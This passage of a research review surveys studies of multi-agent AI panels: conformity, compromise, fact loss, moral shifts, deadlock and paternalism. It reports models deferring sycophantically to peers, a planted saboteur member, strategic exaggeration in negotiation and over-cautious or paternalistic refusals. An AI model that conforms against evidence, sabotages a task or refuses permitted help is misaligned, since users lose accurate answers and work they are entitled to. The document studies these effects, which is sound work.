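Jurors who strike a bargain usually know that they disagree, whereas people in the Abilene paradox agree without realising it. Harvey took the name from his own story of a hot afternoon in Texas, when his father-in-law suggested driving 53 miles to Abilene for dinner. Everyone went along. After a miserable trip in a car without air conditioning, they discovered that none of them had wanted to go. The father-in-law had suggested it only because he thought the others were bored.

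If the story is accurate, the whole family preferred to stay at home, so the trip was Pareto-dominated. That makes the trip a closer match for Panel B than a compromise verdict is. But the story is one man's recollection, and people who have had a bad time may exaggerate how reluctant they were at the start.

There is much better evidence for the misunderstanding behind the story, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. People privately reject a view, wrongly believe that most others accept it, and keep quiet. This can create a false consensus, but psychologists use the term "false consensus effect" for nearly the reverse, overestimating how many people share one's own opinion.

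In a 1993 study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students were less comfortable with heavy drinking on campus than they believed the average student was. At least some of them must have misjudged themselves or other students. James Westphal and Michael Bednar found something similar on company boards in 2005. Outside directors underestimated how far their colleagues shared their worries about the company's strategy, which made them less likely to speak up and helped failing strategies survive.

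The board study comes closest to measuring an Abilene paradox. It links directors' misreading of each other's views to their silence, and that silence to the board's decisions. But it doesn't show that whole boards kept plans every member wanted to drop, because a director can worry about a strategy and still prefer it to the alternatives.

### Which of these causes could affect AI models?

Something fairly close to human social pressure also affects AI models. Several models conform more when their votes are public, even though they won't have to face colleagues afterwards. Human teams often do well to follow a member they know to be an expert, so deference isn't always a fault.

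Models don't get tired or want to go home, but a developer can create a similar pressure by limiting the number of turns or penalising a failure to agree, as in the training that gave deadlocked negotiators a reward of zero. A long discussion may also make models less accurate, but because of a technical limitation rather than a wish to finish.

Whether members make strategic offers depends on their goals. A model that is only trying to grade an essay correctly gains nothing by exaggerating its score, but agents negotiating for different people could gain a great deal by exaggerating if they knew that another model would split the difference between their proposals. That model would play much the same role as a wage arbitrator, and a developer could require it to choose one proposal unchanged.

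Some of an arbitrator's reasons for compromising apply less well to AI models. Bloom suggests that arbitrators may split the difference to look fair, so that both sides will hire them again, or to save themselves work. A model isn't trying to get rehired, but training on human approval could still reward answers that look balanced. This is a guess, and the wage experiments provide no evidence for it. Bloom's other suggestion, that the offers contain useful information, applies easily to a model that reads other models' answers.

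The severity shift could also occur in a panel of AI models. If the arguments for caution are easier to make than the arguments for helping, discussion could push every member towards refusal. On another question, it could push them all towards permission. This requires only that members respond to arguments and that one side has more persuasive ones, not that members have human emotions.

Models can also misread one another's preferences, as when they changed correct decisions after reading ambiguous comments attributed to colleagues. This mistake should be easier to prevent in a panel of models than on a company board, because directors may hide their doubts even in a private survey, whereas a developer can record each model's ranking before it sees the other members' answers. The rankings may not be perfectly reliable, but the developer could at least use them to see when no member had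 initially preferred the panel's answer.

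## Do models meet in the middle when a question has a right answer?

Chen and colleagues' agents usually settled near the average of their starting numbers, but no number was better than another, so compromising didn't make the answer worse. When a question has a right answer, researchers can measure how much compromising reduces accuracy. In experiments with such questions, models sometimes compromise on a ranking even when one of them knows far more than the others. When they have to pick from a list, they usually settle on an answer that one of them already held.

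### One expert on a team of four

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, gave teams of four models three exercises that psychologists use to study human groups. In the two survival exercises, the team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. In the third, the team ranks four candidates for student president, and the information that all members have in common favors the wrong candidate. The team's error is the total number of places by which its ranking differs from the correct one, so an item ranked third that belongs first adds two.

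Each model first gave a ranking alone. The team then talked for four rounds and decided the result by a majority vote over the members' final answers. Because a vote doesn't average the answers, any compromise had to happen in the discussion. In the main version, only one member received the expert information, and the researchers told some teams which member it was.

| Average error | One expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
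|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Survival at sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Naming the expert made almost no difference in the survival exercises. The teams did badly when three members knew less than the fourth. Teams whose four members all had the expert information did about as well as one expert alone, so discussion itself was not the problem.

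One conversation about the Moon shows how this happened. A non-expert wanted to move a portable heater up to seventh place. The expert refused, explaining that the crew would be on the light side of the Moon and that their spacesuits controlled the temperature. Another non-expert called these points valid but, without answering them, proposed moving the heater up to eighth as a compromise.

The instructions had told members to start from the expert's ranking and to "avoid compromising or averaging". The researchers also used software to search for better wording, which produced a prompt telling members to copy the expert exactly. On the Moon exercise, this prompt cut the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8, still higher than the expert's own error of 13.6.

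Across about 30 conversations per exercise, teams whose non-experts proposed more compromises fell further behind their expert. The correlation was 0.55 for the Moon exercise and 0.69 for the student election, but only 0.18 for survival at sea, which is not statistically significant. In the first two exercises, teams whose non-experts deferred to the expert more often fell less far behind, with correlations of −0.44 and −0.68 between deference and the shortfall. Another model classified the remarks, and two people who checked 50 of the conversations agreed with 94% of its labels.

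These correlations don't prove that compromise caused the errors. Teams with more to disagree about have more chances to compromise and may also be more likely to make errors. But they also have more chances to defer, and deference was correlated with smaller errors, so the amount of disagreement can't be the whole explanation.

Larger teams also fell further behind. Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight, each with one expert, and found correlations of 0.32 to 0.59 between team size and the shortfall. Averaging would produce this pattern. Suppose the expert correctly ranks an item 12th and every other member ranks it 4th. The average is 8th in a team of two, 6th in a team of four and 5th in a team of eight. But the expert's share of the votes also shrinks as the team grows, which would hurt the result even if nobody compromised.

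The same tendency may protect a team from a bad member. In a separate test, one member received the worst possible survival ranking and instructions to make the team fail, yet the team's error hardly rose. Pappu and colleagues suggest that the discussion diluted the saboteur's view just as it had diluted the expert's. But they ran each set-up only three times, and the other members may have recognised the bad ranking or outvoted it.

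Pappu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which human groups generally matched their best member once they knew who it was. The researchers suspect that models do worse because developers train them to be agreeable, but did not test this by comparing trained models with the same models before that training.

### What the headline figure measures

The same researchers tested teams on 100 questions from each of five standard benchmarks and reported that the teams fell between 6.3% and 41.1% short of their best member. Here "best member" means whichever model got each question right, so the teams were compared with an ideal panel that picks the right member every time, a standard no single model could meet.

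| Correct answers (%) | Vote without discussion | Team, expert not named | Best single model | Team, expert named | Right member every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 83 | 86 | 86.5 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73 | 76 | 78 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 44 | 51 | 52 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 14 | 28 | 29 | 36 | 47.5 |
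| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 61 | 63 | 73.5 | 75 | 79 |

The reported gaps compare the ideal with teams that did not know who the expert was, but the paper's conclusion says that teams fell this far short "even when told who the expert is". The same calculation gives gaps of 3.7% to 24.2% for teams that did know.

Teams that were told which member was the expert beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. They had an advantage over any single model, because the researchers chose as each question's expert the member that had answered it best. A team that always copied the expert would have come close to the ideal, but these teams used only part of what they were told.

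Without that help, teams came within two percentage points of the best model on four of the five benchmarks, and discussion beat a simple vote on all five. The difference was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-5 scored 29% alone and none of the other three members scored above 15%. A simple vote scored 14%, but the team scored 28% after discussion, mostly because discussion kept GPT-5 from being outvoted.

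### When members choose from a list

Members that propose different places in a ranking can usually settle on one in between, but a multiple-choice question may have no middle answer. To agree, they then have to adopt one of the available answers. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens in groups of three copies of the same model. They used three small models and 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgement and safety.

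A model may change its answer because it gets another chance to think, so the researchers ran every question in two ways. In the debate, each member saw the others' latest answers and reasons before it answered again. In the reflection control, each member received the same message without the others' responses, for the same number of rounds. Any difference between the two must come from reading the other members' responses.

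Without such a control, researchers can credit discussion with gains that each model could have made alone. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), teams of five copies of a model raised their average score on school maths problems from 34% to 62% over three rounds. But the gain was almost the same whether a model had one teammate or 29. The prompts also asked for the answer before the reasoning, so much of the improvement probably came from the chance to reason before answering again.

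In Batra and colleagues' experiment, groups that began split two to one became unanimous 2.1 to 2.7 times as often in the debate as in the reflection control. Depending on the model, 73% to 83% of the groups that reached unanimity through debate adopted the answer that two members had given at the start. The other 17% to 27% includes groups that adopted the third member's answer, so the share that settled on an answer nobody had given at the start must be smaller.

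The majority's advantage was smaller than it may appear from these figures. If each group had adopted the opening answer of a member picked at random, the majority's answer would have won 67% of the time. And for two of the three models, groups that rejected the majority's answer were about as likely to be right as groups that kept it.

Many members seem to have switched as soon as they read the others' messages. The researchers made models answer at that point, before they had written any reasoning. When a member of a debate was about to change its answer, this early reply already matched the new answer between 49% and 65% of the time, compared with between 13% and 35% in the reflection control. So the reasoning that a member writes after reading the others' messages may often explain a choice it has already made.

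The debates improved accuracy only slightly. Compared with a vote on the opening answers, they added 1.2 percentage points for two models and an inconclusive 0.5 for the third. They also made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than in the reflection control. For two of the models, when the opening majority was wrong, groups ended up unanimous on that wrong answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% and 43% when the members only reflected.

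Members that agree on an answer don't necessarily agree on the reasons. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, found that when members chose the same answer to a medical question, their reasons were slightly less alike after a debate than before it. This may be a mild form of spurious unanimity, though reasons can differ without contradicting one another.

A panel can also choose between complete written answers. In *DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026), five small models each drafted answers to 270 questions. In the simplest method, GPT-4o read the five drafts for a question and picked the best. In the most elaborate, separate agents defended each draft in a debate before GPT-4o picked one. The simplest method won 82.5% of the time and the debate 13.8%.

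This result doesn't measure compromise, because every method returned one of the original drafts unchanged. Deliberation appears to have lost heavily, but GPT-4o also judged which method had won, so it was largely comparing its own first choice with the alternatives. A second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with only 68.4% of its verdicts. The four methods' win rates add up to about 100%, so they seem to be shares of all the wins rather than the results of separate matches against the simple method.

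### When discussion beats the average

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) found in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* that models discussing numbers can do better than taking the mean of their answers, which would be impossible if they always met in the middle. The researchers put three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a simulated chat room to exchange messages of about seven words for up to ten rounds. The models were told to try to reach a consensus and nearly always did.

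In the first study, the models estimated from a photograph how many plastic discs were in a jar. The mean of a group's opening estimates was typically wrong by a factor of about 2.8, and its consensus by a factor of about 2.5. The models' estimates also improved, but by less, when they saw one another's numbers without talking. The consensus again beat the mean of the group's opening answers when the models rated conference papers, looked for sabotage in records of another AI agent's work, and forecast results at the 2026 football World Cup.

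The football forecasts suggest how the groups improved. In 31 of the 44 forecasts, the groups' consensus gave the favourite a better chance than the same models had given it, on average, separately. Discussion generally made the models more confident in the favourite, whereas simply averaging their forecasts would have left the figure unchanged. The added confidence helped because favourites won 35 times. Betting prices implied only about 30 wins, so some of the improvement may have been luck.

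The models also seem to have accepted the results privately, rather than just complying in public. After the discussions about sabotage, each model gave another rating in private and was free to return to its original one. In 417 of 447 cases, it repeated the consensus exactly, although it might have copied the agreed number because it was in the transcript.

Two results limit the case for discussion. Groups made of three copies of one model gained nothing from talking in either study that included such groups. In three of the four studies, the best single model beat the mixed group. Google's model was best at counting discs and forecasting football, and Anthropic's was best at rating papers. But Google's was the least accurate at spotting sabotage, so a developer who chose one model for everything could easily have chosen badly.

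### Why compromise helps some panels and hurts others

The kind of answer is part of the explanation. Errors in numerical estimates can partly cancel, as with the estimates of how long the winter crossing takes, but they don't cancel on a multiple-choice question, where two members who make the same mistake will outvote one who is right.

Fortuna and Bertalanič showed the difference with five small models from different developers. They asked the models for rough estimates of quantities, such as how many ancestors a person has, and measured errors in powers of ten. The combined estimate had an average error of 1.45, compared with 1.80 for the best member. When the same five models voted on questions with definite answers, they scored 2.5 percentage points below their best member. The models didn't discuss their answers in either test, so these results come only from how the answers were combined.

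Yet compromise did harm in rankings, where each place is also a number. Whether compromise helps also depends on the members' expertise and on whether their errors point the same way. Suppose a panel of *n* members takes the mean of their estimates, and each member's error is independent and zero on average. The mean is at least as accurate as the expert if no other member's typical error is more than √(*n* + 1) times the expert's. On a panel of four, the other three can have typical errors about 2.2 times as large, and the mean will still be at least as accurate as the expert.

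By this formula, a bigger panel can tolerate weaker members, but Pappu and colleagues found the opposite. The formula fails when the non-experts share a mistake, because each additional one then pulls the mean further towards it. The non-experts in the survival exercises probably made similar mistakes, since they were copies of only one or two models and all lacked the same information. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked the same model for an estimate many times and found that about 87% of its squared error was common to all its answers, so averaging any number of answers could remove only the other 13%.

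Discussion can be more accurate than averaging the members' answers if members give more weight to whoever is more reliable. Models do this to some extent. In Batra and colleagues' tests, another member's stated record (strong or poor) affected the models' answers more than its stated status (professor or member of the public). A professor with a poor record had less influence than a member with no description. In Pappu and colleagues' tests, the expert was identified as having given the most accurate ranking, but the teams moved only part of the way toward that ranking.

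The members must also be able to recognise a good argument. This may explain why discussion preserved most of GPT-5's advantage on Humanity's Last Exam, where its teammates were fairly capable models such as Claude Opus 4. On the maths benchmark, where the team was 10.5 percentage points worse than its best member, two of the four members were old models that scored below 40% alone. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

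The clearest evidence of models compromising comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which were already old when the study appeared. A stronger model might more quickly identify the expert's answer about the heater as correct. But if the tendency to compromise comes from training models to be agreeable, greater ability alone may not remove it.

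## What happens when models deliberate on moral questions?

Moral questions usually have no answer key, so researchers can't measure how much accuracy a discussion costs. They can still compare a group's verdict with the verdicts its members gave at the start. That comparison can come out in four ways:

- One side wins: the group adopts a verdict that some of its members already held.
- The middle: the group settles between its members' opening views.
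- A shift: the group goes further in one direction than any member did at first.
- Deadlock: the members never agree.

Experiments have found signs of all four, though there is little evidence for the middle. The models tested are older than those in use in late 2026. Most date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest are Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5.

### A thousand disputes about blame

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. The forum has five verdicts: the poster is to blame, the other party is, both are, neither is, or there isn't enough information. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate the 1,000 disputes, out of about 3,300, that divided commenters most.

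The debates followed two formats. In parallel debate, two models gave their verdicts and reasons at the same time, read each other's, and answered again, stopping when they agreed or after four rounds. In sequential debate, the models took turns, so later ones saw the earlier verdicts before giving their own. The models were told to prioritize the correct verdict and not to switch just to reach agreement.

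These are the results of the parallel debates, as shares of all 1,000 disputes.

| | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed its opening verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

Some of these figures are inconsistent. The outcomes for Claude and Gemini add up to 103%, and Gemini's 41.2% is higher than the paper's other counts seem to allow. But the gap between GPT and the other two is far too large for such errors to explain.

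### When one side wins

GPT rarely changed its verdict in parallel debate, and did so in only six disputes against Gemini. It usually opened by blaming the other party, and its opponents often came to agree. When Claude and GPT opened with different verdicts, Claude most often switched from blaming both parties to blaming only the other party (26.5% of these debates), and next most often from blaming neither to blaming the other party (15.3%). Against GPT, Gemini most often switched from blaming the poster to blaming the other party (32.5%).

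The paper calls these last percentages shares of dilemmas, but they seem to leave out the disputes that a pair settled immediately. In the same table, GPT blames the other party in the dilemma to the end of an unresolved debate with Gemini in 29.3% of cases, yet only 17.4% of all their debates ended unresolved.

GPT behaved very differently in sequential debate. It agreed with Claude in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude spoke first, but only about 40% of the time when GPT did. Gemini also usually agreed in the first round when it spoke second, whichever model it followed.

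Sachdeva and van Nuenen used a statistical model to separate a model's tendency to repeat its own last verdict from its tendency to copy one that another model has just given. If another model had already given a verdict in the same round, the odds that GPT would give it too were 9.2 times as high. So if GPT would otherwise have had a 10% chance of saying "both", seeing one other model say it would raise that chance to about 51%. The odds were 5.2 times as high for Gemini and 1.03 times as high for Claude, which is practically no effect. GPT's own previous verdict had a similar effect on its next one, multiplying the odds by 8.3. GPT therefore looks stubborn when it has to answer before reading the other models' verdicts, and compliant when it can read them first.

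When all three models took turns, nearly every debate ended in agreement, but the speaking order still affected the verdict. When GPT went first and Claude last, the group blamed the other party in over 70% of disputes. That effect disappeared when Claude went second.

When models came to agree on a verdict, their reasons usually became more similar too. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled up to five values in each explanation. In debates where Claude and Gemini overcame an initial disagreement, the overlap between their values rose from 0.27 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical. In debates where they still disagreed at the end, it rose only from 0.27 to 0.31. In Wang and Yang's medical debates, by contrast, members' reasons became slightly less alike.

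After changing their verdicts, Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT's appeals to personal liberty, which could affect how a panel treats users' autonomy. This overlap doesn't prove that one model persuaded another, because a model that has switched sides has to defend its new verdict and may reuse its opponent's reasons.

### Agreement with fewer facts

If all the members are copies of one model, the majority often settles on the answer that the model gives when asked directly. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave each copy some of the facts of a case and a position to defend on a yes-or-no question. They used 710 disputes from the same Reddit forum and 1,044 news stories, and tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5. The copies' positions grew more alike over three rounds. On the Reddit disputes, the final majority matched the model's direct answer in 66% to 76%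 of cases.

That pull is moderate, because two unrelated sets of yes-or-no answers would match about half the time, and more often if both leaned the same way. The pull also makes a panel less likely to choose what no member would, since a copy that drops its assigned position for its usual answer moves towards what it would choose alone.

The discussions also left out much of the information the copies started with. Wan and colleagues used a judge model to check which facts still appeared in the messages after each round, especially critical facts, whose omission could change how someone judges the case. In the Reddit disputes, when all the copies could read one another's messages, GPT-4.1's groups had dropped just over half of the critical facts by the third round, compared with 23% for Gemini 3's groups and 22% for Qwen 3.5's. The remaining facts also tended to be more general than the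 lost ones. A panel discussing the winter crossing might start by noting that the hiker has done the route twice before, and end up saying only that mountains are dangerous in winter.

These figures could overstate the loss, because a model may still use a fact it doesn't repeat. But discussion clearly made the loss worse. On the news stories, GPT-4.1's groups dropped 68% of the critical facts, compared with 19% when the copies wrote three rounds without reading one another's messages.

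The damage to the verdicts is harder to estimate. The researchers measured it using only less controversial disputes that a single model had judged correctly with all the facts. Groups got 19.2% of these wrong, but they could not have done better than the single model, because it had judged every one correctly.

Two obvious remedies did little. Telling the copies to be stubborn preserved their disagreement but not the facts. Most of the apparent benefit of mixing models seems to come from including Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5, which drop fewer facts anyway. A group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the critical facts in the news stories, compared with 36% for a group of three OpenAI models. But groups made up only of GPT-4.1, only of Gemini 3 or only of Qwen 3.5 had kept 32%, 65% and 72%, an average of 56%.

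### Different members, same policy

Changing a panel's members can change its arguments without changing its decision. *Simulating Ethics* (2025) describes two debates about how to share out ventilators when a hospital has too few. In each, six AI personas discussed four possible policies and then voted in secret. A consequentialist, an intensive-care nurse, a disability-rights advocate and a virtue ethicist took part in both. A Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist joined them in the first debate, and a Kantian philosopher and a legal adviser in the second.

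Both panels voted four to two for the same policy. It ranks patients by their chances of recovery and breaks ties with a lottery that slightly favours health workers and people from deprived areas. But the vote tables in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* show that only the disability-rights advocate supported the policy both times.

In the first debate, the nurse and the consequentialist preferred a policy that lets doctors take a ventilator from one patient and give it to another with better prospects. In the second, the legal adviser argued that this could break the law, and the nurse and the consequentialist voted for the lottery. The virtue ethicist switched from the lottery to a policy that forbids such transfers. So three of the four continuing personas changed their votes, although the paper's abstract refers to four changed positions.

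Four personas chose the lottery policy in each secret ballot, so some members did want it, even though it looks like a compromise that considers patients' prospects without taking ventilators away from anyone. The personas had to choose from a fixed list and couldn't write a hybrid policy. Each panel debated only once, so some of the changed votes may be due to chance. The personas also sometimes cited studies that don't exist, so a persuasive argument in these debates wasn't necessarily sound.

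### Do models meet in the middle?

In the Reddit disputes, "both are to blame" lies between blaming the poster and blaming the other party. Claude and Gemini often moved towards it when they debated each other. Gemini went from blaming the poster to blaming both in 20.2% of cases, and Claude went from blaming the other party to blaming both in 12.8%. These percentages, too, seem to cover only debates that opened in disagreement, so they come to about 10% and 6% of all 1,000 disputes.

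Neither change shows that the two models compromised. Claude opened with "both" in 21% of all disputes, so Gemini may often have been accepting Claude's verdict. For the models to start on opposite sides and settle on "both", the two changes must happen in the same debate. This happened in at most 12.8% of the debates that opened in disagreement, and perhaps in far fewer.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen don't report how many debates ended on a verdict that neither model had opened with. But they have published the debates, so anyone could count these cases by comparing each final verdict with the two opening ones.

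Even that count would not be quite enough, because a model's opening verdict in a debate isn't always the one it would give alone. When Gemini judged the disputes alone, it blamed both parties about 24% of the time. In the first round of parallel debates, before it had read anything from the other model, it did so only 6% or 7% of the time. Switching from the solo instructions to the debate instructions was apparently enough to change its answers. A debate could therefore end on "both" when neither model had opened with it, and still match what Gemini would have said alone.

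One published debate shows how a compromise can fail. A man doesn't want to spend his savings on a trip to Disneyland, and his girlfriend says the trip is a dealbreaker. Gemini first blamed the girlfriend, while Claude and GPT blamed nobody. In the third round, Gemini switched to blaming both, partly because the man hadn't tried to find a middle ground. Claude welcomed this as a "move toward compromise", but it and GPT still blamed nobody, and Gemini joined them in the last round.

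All three models had agreed that the man was not at fault before Gemini offered the seemingly moderate verdict of blaming both. If the others had accepted, the panel would have blamed him even though every member had originally cleared him.

### Going further than any member

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* gives the clearest evidence that discussion can move a group in one direction instead of towards a midpoint. The models were GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and QwQ. In each group, two or three copies of one model discussed an act for six rounds to try to reach a consensus, and rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. If the copies had only averaged their views, the group's ratings would have been about the same as the model's usual ones.

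When the act directly harmed one person to help more people, discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8. The effect was largest for Gemma 3, at about 5.2, and Qwen 3, at about 3.4. For the other four models it was between 1.8 and 2.2, though GPT-4.1's ratings rose significantly only in groups of three. Discussion did not significantly change ratings when the harm was indirect, as in flipping a switch that will kill one person and save several.

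All six models' average solo ratings for direct harm were below the neutral point of 4, from 2.7 for GPT-4.1 to 3.6 for QwQ. A small rise therefore moved a group closer to the middle of the scale, but not closer to the middle of its members' views.

Some groups went much further. In one published discussion, two copies of a model considered a dilemma in which an enemy doctor orders a parent to hand over one of two children for a fatal experiment, and will take both if the parent refuses. The first copy rated the acceptability of choosing a child at 2, and the second rated it at 3. They took turns praising each other's reasoning and raising their scores until both reached 6. One raised its score to 7 in its private reflection afterwards. This resembles the severity shift in human juries, though a single discussion can't show how often groups of models go beyond all their members' opening views.

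It also can't show whether the shift was an improvement. In Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' experiment, models discussed how many discs were in a jar, and their private estimates afterwards also went beyond the group's consensus. But in that case the researchers knew the number of discs, so they could check that the estimates had become more accurate.

The tendency to accept more harm reversed in some cases on a separate set of dilemmas about acts and omissions. Groups of Qwen 2.5 became less accepting of harmful acts than the model was alone, and groups of GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 became less accepting of harmful omissions.

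In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' solo answers predict their answers as a group. They used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3. The models rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with 90 moral statements, both alone and in groups of six. Some groups were copies of one model, and others contained one of each. For most models, the group ratings differed from the solo ratings, sometimes because the groups moved towards the ends of the scale.

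The researchers concluded that solo answers don't reliably predict group answers, but this may be too pessimistic. If groups consistently exaggerated their members' leanings, a developer could measure the exaggeration and allow for it.

However, the two studies seem to disagree about the direction of the shift. The models in *MAEBE* tended to reject harming people for a greater good when they answered alone, so groups that exaggerated this view would accept less harm. The groups in the other study accepted more. The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference. Erisken and colleagues reversed both the statements and the answer scale, so a model with consistent views would give the same number. Most models' ratings of harm changed considerably, and some crossed the neutral point.

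A group's rating can also change with little support from the reasons its members give. In one published discussion, six models considered whether people in a survival situation have a duty to share food equally with a stranger. At least five of them started at the neutral rating of 4. The group then settled on 5, for slight agreement, even though its members continued to argue that people may put their own survival first. A supervisor model passed messages between the members and left out the ratings, so they weren't simply copying each other's ratings.

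Models also differed in how openly they deferred to one another. A judge model attributed convergence to peer pressure in 62.8% of the relevant responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, but in only 0.2% of those from Gemini. These labels rest on one sentence of reasoning per answer, so a higher rate may mean that a model was more influenced by the others' views, or just that it mentioned them more often.

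### Deadlock

Models can fail to agree even when they change their verdicts often. Llama 3.1 8B, which Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested separately, changed its verdict more than any other model. It failed to reach agreement in 28% to 31% of its debates, about twice as often as the larger 70B version.

Pressure to agree doesn't always produce more agreement. In one variation, the researchers told the three main models that consensus mattered as much as correctness. The share of debates left unresolved fell from 17.4% to 7.3% between GPT and Gemini, and from 9.4% to 6.2% between Claude and GPT. It rose slightly between Claude and Gemini, from 11.5% to 12.9%, even though both models changed their verdicts more often.

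In *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026), a simulation of the film *12 Angry Men*, 17 of the 18 trials ended in a hung jury. In the film, one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit a young man of murder. Twelve copies of either GPT-4o or Llama 4 Scout played the jurors, each with its character's occupation, biases and main arguments. Ersoz ran three versions of the simulation three times with each model.

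| Average vote changes per trial | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Jurors start with the film's votes | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Same, with an instruction to be open-minded | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Jurors choose their own starting votes | 0.7 | 3.3 |

The only verdict was an acquittal by Llama jurors who had chosen their own starting votes. Telling Llama jurors to be open-minded tripled the number of times they changed their votes, but none of those juries reached a verdict.

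Ersoz attributes GPT-4o's rigidity to heavier training on human feedback. Pappu and colleagues suspected that similar training made models too agreeable, so it can't fully explain both results. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout also differ in many other ways, and three trials per version are too few to separate the causes. The roles the jurors played may matter more, since the characters' biases gave them a reason to hold firm.

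Other models drift towards agreement without being told to. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), small Llama 3.2 agents ended most of their 362 debates with similar statements, and the statements were more similar after longer debates. But the study measured similarity of meaning, and two statements can share most of their ideas and still reach different conclusions.

The juries also hung because all twelve jurors had to agree on one of two verdicts. When GPT-4o's jurors started with the film's votes, eleven to one for conviction, only one vote changed per trial on average. If two thirds of the votes had been enough, as they now are in Scotland, these juries would have convicted the defendant whom the film's jury acquits.

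## Do panels of models lean towards paternalistic answers?

Nobody has shown that panels of models are generally more paternalistic than their members. A majority vote can make a panel less cautious than its average member, while a veto or a misleading message can make it much more cautious. The result depends mainly on how cautious each member is on its own and how the panel handles disagreement.

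### When is an answer paternalistic?

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, solely because one believes it will benefit them. A panel advising the hiker on the winter crossing could meet this definition in at least four ways.

| What the panel does | Paternalistic if | Not paternalistic if |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds route details | It thinks the hiker can't be trusted with them | It doubts that its details are correct |
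| Repeats the warnings | It wants to wear down a hiker who has already heard them | The hiker asked for a full safety briefing |
| Insists on a guide | It wants to protect the hiker | The law requires a guide |
| Alerts mountain rescue | It overrides the hiker's wish to be left alone | The hiker asked it to raise the alarm after a missed check-in |

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that it is paternalistic to put your own judgment in place of another person's, on a matter that is properly theirs to decide, because you think yours is better. By that standard, a panel's refusal to give the route can be paternalistic even if it has no effect on what the hiker does. This answers the objection that the refusal doesn't limit anyone's liberty, since the hiker can still go and can look for the route elsewhere.

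A refusal meant to protect other people is not paternalistic. If the panel declines because an avalanche on this route could bury a village road, it is limiting the hiker's choice for someone else's sake. Most studies of refusals use requests that could endanger third parties, so the refusals they record may not be paternalistic.

Stating a risk openly is not paternalistic either. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that if someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, we may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if he knows that the bridge may collapse, he should decide for himself whether to cross. Similarly, under a set of written principles for models in *SIGMA* (2026), the model should make clear any risks the person may have missed "and then respect their choice".

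### What models do when they answer alone

A panel can inherit paternalism from its members, so we first need to look at how models answer alone. In *Adaptive Capitulation*, Lee (2026) tested three models on a distressed user who feels that people look down on them. In one version of the conversation, the user asks which luxury item would look impressive. In the others, they ask where to meet someone famous, or how to lose weight, perhaps with appetite suppressants and cosmetic surgery. Each model answered each version 100 times.

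| Average per 100 answers | Claude 4.6 | GPT 5.4 | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that the request would not solve the underlying problem | 93 | 94 | 96 |
| Helped or encouraged the user to pursue it | 0 | 91 | 99 |

All three models nearly always gave the caution, but only GPT and Grok usually helped as well. If the three formed a panel, a majority vote would produce help with a caution, which is what GPT and Grok usually gave on their own. If Claude had a veto, the user would get only the caution. The study's 900 answers came from just three scripts, so they show how consistent the models were on those scripts, not how they treat users in general. Claude's answers are easier to defend if the user's distress made the request less than fully voluntary, which is the kind of case Mill's bridge example allows for.

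Models disagree about autonomy in medicine too. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models and 25 physicians 50 cases, each with two defensible recommendations. One case was whether to discharge a psychiatric patient or hold them involuntarily. In 24 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same recommendation. But when asked about each case ten times, 11 of the 12 models gave the same recommendation every time in at least half of the cases. The models differed considerably in how much weight they gave to patients' wishes, though most fell within the physicians' range.

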